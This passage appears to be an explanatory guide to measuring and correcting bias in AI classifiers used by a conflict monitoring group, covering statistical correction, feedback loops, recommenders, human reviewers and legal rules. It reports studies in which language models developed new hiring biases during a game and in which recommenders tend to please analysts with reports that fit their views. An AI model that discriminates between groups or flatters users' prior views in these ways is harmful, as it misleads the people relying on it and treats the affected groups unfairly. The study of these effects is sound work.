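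Such failures occur when the classifier's errors depend on what is being studied. In the table on state forces and rebels, the classifier labels 87% of the reports correctly but shows a false 11-point gap between the two sides. With 1,000 reports on each side, the margin of error is 4 points, so the gap looks firmly established. Collecting more reports would shrink the margin of error but would not remove the false gap.

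Design-based supervised learning, the method Egami and colleagues propose, replaces every label with a corrected value:

corrected value = g + (R/π)(y − g)

Here g is a prediction of the correct label, based on the classifier's output and anything else known about the report. The hand label is y, R is 1 if someone labelled the report by hand and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that the group would pick it for hand labelling. The analyst then runs the regression on the corrected values.

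Suppose the group hand-labels one report in 100, chosen at random. An unlabelled report with a prediction of 0.3 keeps that value. If someone labelled it an attack, its value becomes 0.3 + 100 × (1 − 0.3) = 70.3. This value is meaningless for a single report, but it makes up for similar errors in the 99 unlabelled reports, so the average across all reports is unbiased.

The chance π can differ between reports, so the group could label one in 20 reports on the army and one in 200 of the rest. But the group has to know the chance for each report, and none can be zero, so it can't reread only the reports the classifier scored highly. The method also doesn't cover reports written after the group draws its sample, such as next month's. Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets and found low bias and reliable intervals.

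If the model supplies probabilities, the group should keep them. When the group stores only labels, a report scored at 0.51 and one scored at 0.99 both become "attack". *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that the choice between storing labels and storing probabilities can materially affect the precision of a corrected regression.

The group also needs separate hand labels for choosing a prompt and for correcting the results. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain that the prompt that scores best on a set of labels probably does so partly by luck. If the group reused those labels for the correction, it would underestimate the errors and correct too little. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10% to 20% of the labels to develop prompts, 40% to 60% to choose between them and 20% to 30% for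 the final check. They also list free software for the corrections, including ppi_py for Python and dsl for R.

All of these methods move the result towards the gold labels, so if the coders who deferred to the army labelled the gold sample, the corrected share for state forces would be about 24%, not the true 40%.

### How often uncorrected labels change a conclusion

In 2025 researchers measured how often models' labelling errors would lead a social scientist to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 language models, from a 1-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing how common a category was in two sets of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They counted a conclusion as wrong if using the model's labels instead of human labels changed the direction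 of the difference or whether it was statistically significant.

GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. Averaged over both kinds of case, the error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Random conclusions would have been wrong about 62% of the time. Even some tasks labelled with high accuracy (F1 scores above 0.93) led to wrong conclusions more than 50% of the time.

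Part of this comes from the strict definition of a wrong conclusion, since changing a few labels can move a borderline result across the significance threshold. Errors were most common near that threshold, but they were still frequent for differences far from it.

The researchers called the problem "LLM hacking", because an analyst can also exploit it on purpose. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. The monitoring group can protect itself by committing to a model, prompt and analysis before it sees any totals. For a stricter safeguard, it can publish the plan first and run it on the next suitable model released, which nobody could have tried beforehand.

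The team also compared ways of combining hand labels with a model's labels. Mixing them without correction gave false differences in 30% to 38% of cases, although the statistical test should allow only 5%. Design-based supervised learning reduced this rate considerably. A related method, which has people label texts that the model is likely to get wrong, brought it down to about 5% with as few as 100 hand labels. However, the corrected analyses missed more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points.

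Using 1,000 hand labels alone worked best on average, with about 20% of conclusions wrong. This is consistent with the proof that a well-tuned correction is never less precise than hand labels, because the proof assumes that the analyst knows the best setting, and a small gold sample gives only a rough estimate of it. Many of the tasks were also so hard for the models that, as with Mistral on hate speech, there was little precision to gain.

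The monitoring group should therefore label its gold sample first and calculate the margin of error from those labels alone. If the margin is narrow enough for the published table, the group doesn't need the classifier for the totals. Otherwise, it can use the R² from the same sample to estimate how many hand labels the classifier could save.

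## Putting the system into use and watching it over time

Even if the monitoring group corrects this year's totals, next year's data can still be biased. The group's counts influence where observers and reporters go, and the group trains its next classifier on their reports. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes its own later training data.

### From Oakland's police records to an urn

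The best-known example is PredPol, a program that told police where to patrol. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the rate it predicts for that place. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded. The American Mathematical Society reports that some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. The algorithm flagged the same neighbourhoods, and it would have targeted Black people about twice as often as white people.

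*Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, Lum's own summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), compares this with estimates from public health surveys, which suggest that drug use was spread much more widely across the city. The estimates assume that people commit drug crimes where they live. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac defend this assumption by noting that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, not selling. They add that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the estimates. When they simulated police finding extra crime wherever the algorithm sent them, the algorithm chose those places more and more often. This would happen even if the original records were representative.

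Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Here is their model applied to a monitoring group with one observer and two districts:

1. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded attack in the north and a black ball for each one in the south.
2. Every week the group draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the observer to the district of that colour.
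3. If the observer finds an attack, the group adds another ball of that colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

Suppose that a visit to either district has a 50% chance of finding an attack, and the group starts with one record from each. The first five weeks might go like this:

| Week | Chance of choosing the north | District visited | Attack found | Records, north | Records, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
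| 1 | 50% | North | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | North | No | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 67% | North | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | South | No | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 75% | North | Yes | 4 | 1 |

The north now has four times as many recorded attacks as the south and an 80% chance of getting the next visit, even though the districts are equally violent. Given the districts' starting records, the north's long-run share of visits is equally likely to settle at any value from 0% to 100%. Starting with a large archive makes that share less random but no more accurate. If two identical districts started with 609 and 379 records, the numbers Ensign and colleagues took from Oakland's two busiest areas, the first would keep getting about 62% of the visits indefinitely.

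When the districts differ, the more violent one eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%. The shift can take a very long time. If each district starts with 100 records, the model implies that the 11% district will have twice as many as the other only after about 3 million visits. The loop runs much faster in a system that discards old records, as PredPol did by training on a recent period.

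Information that doesn't depend on the patrols weakens the feedback loop. In one Oakland simulation, the busiest area should have received 57% of the patrols, based on estimated drug use. It eventually received all of them when the system used only crimes that patrols discovered. The researchers' formula gives the area 60% when residents' reports count equally with those discoveries. This result assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere, but the monitoring group knows from its coverage checks that people in some districts can't report attacks at all.

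Ensign and colleagues also found a way to stop the loop without changing the algorithm. Suppose the observer makes 800 visits to the north and 200 to the south, and each visit has a 10% chance of finding an attack. The group will record about 80 attacks in the north and 20 in the south. If it keeps each northern record with 20% probability and each southern record with 80% probability, it will have about 16 from each district. It can instead keep every record and divide each district's count by its share of the visits, which gives about 80/0.8 = 100 for the north and 20/0.2 = 100 for the south. Neither method works for a district that nobody visits, so the group should choose some destinations at random. The researchers warn that the fix may fail if discovered and reported crimes don't follow the true rates.

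### What later evidence adds

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm themselves and didn't have the predictions that police forces received. The Markup (2021) obtained such predictions and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods that PredPol targeted and those it didn't. This confirms the pattern in Oakland, but it doesn't show that the predictions caused the records to drift.

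A field trial in Los Angeles is the main evidence on the other side. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, compared patrols directed by an algorithm with patrols directed by analysts and found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Two of the three researchers helped to found PredPol. The trial suggests that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in this respect, but the analysts relied on police records too, so both could have had the same bias. The trial also did not follow the records through years of retraining.

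A feedback loop can also form when a model's labels become training data for the next model. Taori and Hashimoto found in *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) that bias grows less when a model's outputs resemble random draws from its training data. In the earlier threshold example, the classifier turned recorded attack rates of 55% and 45% into 100% and 0%. A new model trained on those labels would start from the wider gap. If the group instead drew each label at random, using the classifier's probabilities, the new training set would again have attack rates of about 55% and 45%, so the coders' bias would remain but not grow.

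### Tools that learn what analysts like

Suppose the monitoring group adds a tool that picks the ten most relevant reports for each analyst every morning. Commercial systems of this kind, called recommenders, learn mostly from clicks and similar behaviour. In *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, Stray (2023) examines what would happen if intelligence agencies used recommenders.

People click more on items near the top of a list. If two reports are equally useful, the one the tool happens to put first will get more clicks, and the tool will then rank it higher for everyone else. Researchers know how to estimate and remove this effect. It is harder to correct for analysts who prefer reports that fit what they already think. If an analyst who blames the rebels opens mostly reports of rebel attacks, the tool will supply more of them, and the analyst will see more apparent evidence for that view.

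Stray's more original point is that a slanted reading list can lead to slanted collection of intelligence, because analysts often help decide what an agency gathers. The slanted collection then limits what any tool can recommend. Stray quotes Paul Pillar's account of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion. Policymakers kept asking about certain subjects, agencies concentrated on them, and the volume of reporting made those subjects look like a bigger part of the problem than they were. Stray argues that a recommender could have the same effect.

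He doubts that adjustable settings would be enough, because few people use them and an analyst has to notice a bias before correcting it. His main proposal is to have people regularly rate the quality of a sample of the tool's output. American intelligence agencies already have a rating scale for judging whether a report meets their analytic standards. The ratings could reveal a decline in quality and help train a second model to predict how a rater would score each new report. The tool could then rank reports by predicted quality as well as predicted clicks. He also suggests letting analysts ask for evidence against their current view.

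Skilled raters are expensive, and Stray does not settle who they should be or whether they should rate single reports or a whole day's selection. He accepts that their ratings could, at best, make a system as unbiased as a careful human analyst. He argues from simulations and commercial recommenders and presents no test on an intelligence system, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The monitoring group can still avoid the most obvious risk by never treating a click as a sign that a report is accurate or important.

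### Preferences that models form for themselves

A language model that has access to its earlier decisions can develop a new bias without any retraining. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago had models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, the model chose one of four applicants for a job, each from a different invented group (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and was then told whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job.

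The jobs fell into four types, such as doctors and teachers in one and janitors and cashiers in another. The researchers measured how far each group ended up in its own type of job:

stratification = 2 − (average entropy of the groups' job types)

Entropy measures how evenly a group's hires are spread over the four types. It is 2 if they are spread equally and 0 if they are all in one type. The score also runs from 0 to 2, but a higher score means a less even spread. Random hiring scored 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. People scored 0.84, and the newest models averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 the highest at 1.83. Within each model family, newer and larger models separated the groups more, although such models do better on standard bias tests.

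The groups mostly got different jobs each time the game restarted, as they did with human players, so the models were not simply repeating a stereotype from pretraining. But when Claude Sonnet 4 answered without written reasoning, its choices were much more alike from game to game, so some of its preference may have existed before the game.

Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that the published version covers 15 models. According to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, the newest were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the pattern held.

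With a 90% success rate, a player loses nothing by repeating a choice that worked, so the game rewards hasty conclusions. At a 10% success rate, the models explored more and separated the groups less. Telling them to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective remedy was a bonus of 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group already hired for that type of job. With this bonus, nearly all the models scored below random hiring. If the groups had differed in their chances of success, though, the bonus could have led to fewer successful hires.

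The monitoring group would face the same problem if it let a model choose which districts to investigate and gave it feedback after each visit on whether the observer had found an attack. The group could add a similar bonus for districts with few visits. It should also clear the model's memory from time to time and check whether the model comes to favor the same districts again.

### Whether people correct the machine

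Many organisations rely on human reviewers to catch biased output. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with recommendations from a simulated language model. When the recommendations were racially neutral, participants chose candidates of different races about equally often. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured the same race in up to 90% of their choices.

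People don't necessarily trust machines more than they trust other people. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants received advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that contradicted the advice. Participants, including the civil servants in the third experiment, were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. The civil servants did not, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm for childcare benefits had made them more careful.

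The Debrief reports that in a University College London study of 1,401 people, biased AI made participants' own judgements more biased. The effect was weaker when they believed the advice came from a person, and accurate AI improved their judgements. People can also be too sceptical of algorithms. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had been more accurate.

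These results are compatible, because the Washington experiment compared biased advice with neutral advice, while the Dutch ones compared machine advice with human advice. People can be strongly influenced by a recommendation without caring that a machine made it. The influence can also last. Scientific American describes a 2023 experiment in which people kept making the same biased errors as an AI model after they stopped using it.

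The monitoring group can't assume that reviewers will remove the classifier's bias. It should have reviewers record their own label before they see the classifier's, and count how often they then change it. If they nearly always adopt the classifier's label, including when it is wrong, the review adds little protection.

### What to write down before use

Before the group relies on its classifier, it should write down what the system can't do and what would make the group stop using it. If it waits until a problem appears, people who depend on the monthly table will have a reason to excuse the error. The record might look like this:

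| Subject | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Monthly totals for aid agencies; not for accusing individual units |
| Sources | Every outlet, with its dates, language, owner and share of events |
| Categories | The codebook version, with the rule for deaths in crossfire |
| Labelling | Who labelled the texts, what they could see, and how often they disagreed |
| Models | The pretrained model's exact version, prompts, thresholds and later changes |
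| Errors by group | Misses 40% of army attacks and 12% of rebel attacks in the interview check |
| Known gaps | Two border districts where nobody could report between March and June |
| Withdrawal | Stop publishing automatic totals if the gap in miss rates exceeds 10 points in two successive samples |

Under its own rule, the group could not publish uncorrected totals from a classifier with the errors in this table. It would first have to repair the classifier or measure each side's error rates well enough to correct the totals. The record should also show which person can withdraw the system and what will replace it, such as estimates from hand-labelled reports alone.

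### Legal duties and professional standards

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers much of this record for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and policing. Providers must document where their data came from and how they prepared and labelled it, look for gaps in the data, and examine it for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The article doesn't specify which groups to compare, which error rate to use or how large a difference is acceptable.

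Article 10 does not yet apply in December 2026. It was due to take effect in August, but a new regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The regulation also added Article 4a, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes as a new legal basis for using special-category data to detect bias. Testers may need such data, which include ethnicity, health and political opinions, to compare error rates.

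A classifier that counts attacks in news reports for aid agencies would probably not be high-risk, but the same software might be if an immigration office used it to assess asylum claims. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the rule may not apply to many intelligence systems.

American federal agencies follow a different rule when buying large language models. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, requires contracts to include two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards "ideological dogmas". Agencies must ask the seller for its rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report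 outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests.

The memorandum doesn't set a required test or a limit on bias, and it doesn't define "ideological dogma." Agencies decide whether to apply the memorandum to other kinds of AI, so a small classifier like the monitoring group's could fall outside it. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

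Individual agencies can ask for more. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires an impact assessment before purchase and monitoring after deployment. It also tells contracting officers to ask for a description of where the data came from, minimum accuracy levels, and a plan for testing and reducing bias. The department leaves the accuracy levels to each contract and doesn't say which groups to test.

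The relevant standard for American intelligence analysts is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which Stray wants to use as a basis for rating recommenders. The 2015 version requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. If an analysis uses counts from a classifier, the classifier's error rates seem to belong in the description of methods. But the directive sets standards for finished analysis and doesn't cover how to test a classifier or how much error to tolerate.

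The three rules also cover different senses of "bias". Article 10 is mainly about unfair treatment, the American memorandum about partisan slant, and the directive about errors of judgement and political influence, so a system could satisfy one rule and fail the others.

### Checking a system that is already running

Once the classifier is running, the easiest check is to reread the reports it marks as attacks, but this can't reveal the attacks it misses. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive each month, of which 400 describe attacks on civilians. At first the classifier marks 400 reports, and 320 of them are right. A year later the army has started calling its raids "clearance operations", and the classifier marks only 250 reports, of which 200 are right. Both times, rereading the marked reports would show that 80% are correct. But the miss rate has risen from 20% to 50%, and the published total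 has fallen by more than a third even though 400 reports a month still describe attacks. Correcting the total with last year's error rates would lower it further, to about 210.

To detect this and to correct its totals, the group needs a fresh gold sample at regular intervals. It should draw the sample at random from everything that arrives, including reports that an early filter removed or a model refused to label. The classifier's output should not affect which reports are chosen, and the people labelling them should not see it. In this example, 1,000 unmarked reports drawn at random would contain about 8 missed attacks at the start and about 21 a year later.

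The group should again break the results down by actor and region. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million job applications that one company's algorithms had assessed. Earlier studies of such data had pooled all the positions and found little harm to minority groups. Bommasani and colleagues instead examined each position separately and found that about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the outcomes met the American legal standard for adverse impact on Black applicants.

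Even when nothing has changed, about one check in 20 will fall outside a 95% margin of error by chance. Requiring two such results in a row reduces this to about one in 400 if the samples are independent, but it delays the response to a real problem. The group might warn readers after the first result and withdraw the totals after the second.

A second, fixed set of reports helps to find out why errors are growing. The group should run the classifier on this set every month and after each update from a supplier. If the outputs change, someone has changed the model or its settings. If they stay the same while the errors in the fresh sample grow, the news has changed, and the group probably needs new training reports. It can add the reports from an old gold sample to the training set, but must then stop using them to test the classifier.

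To find attacks that nobody reported, the group has to keep sending some observers to districts chosen at random, including ones where its records show no violence.
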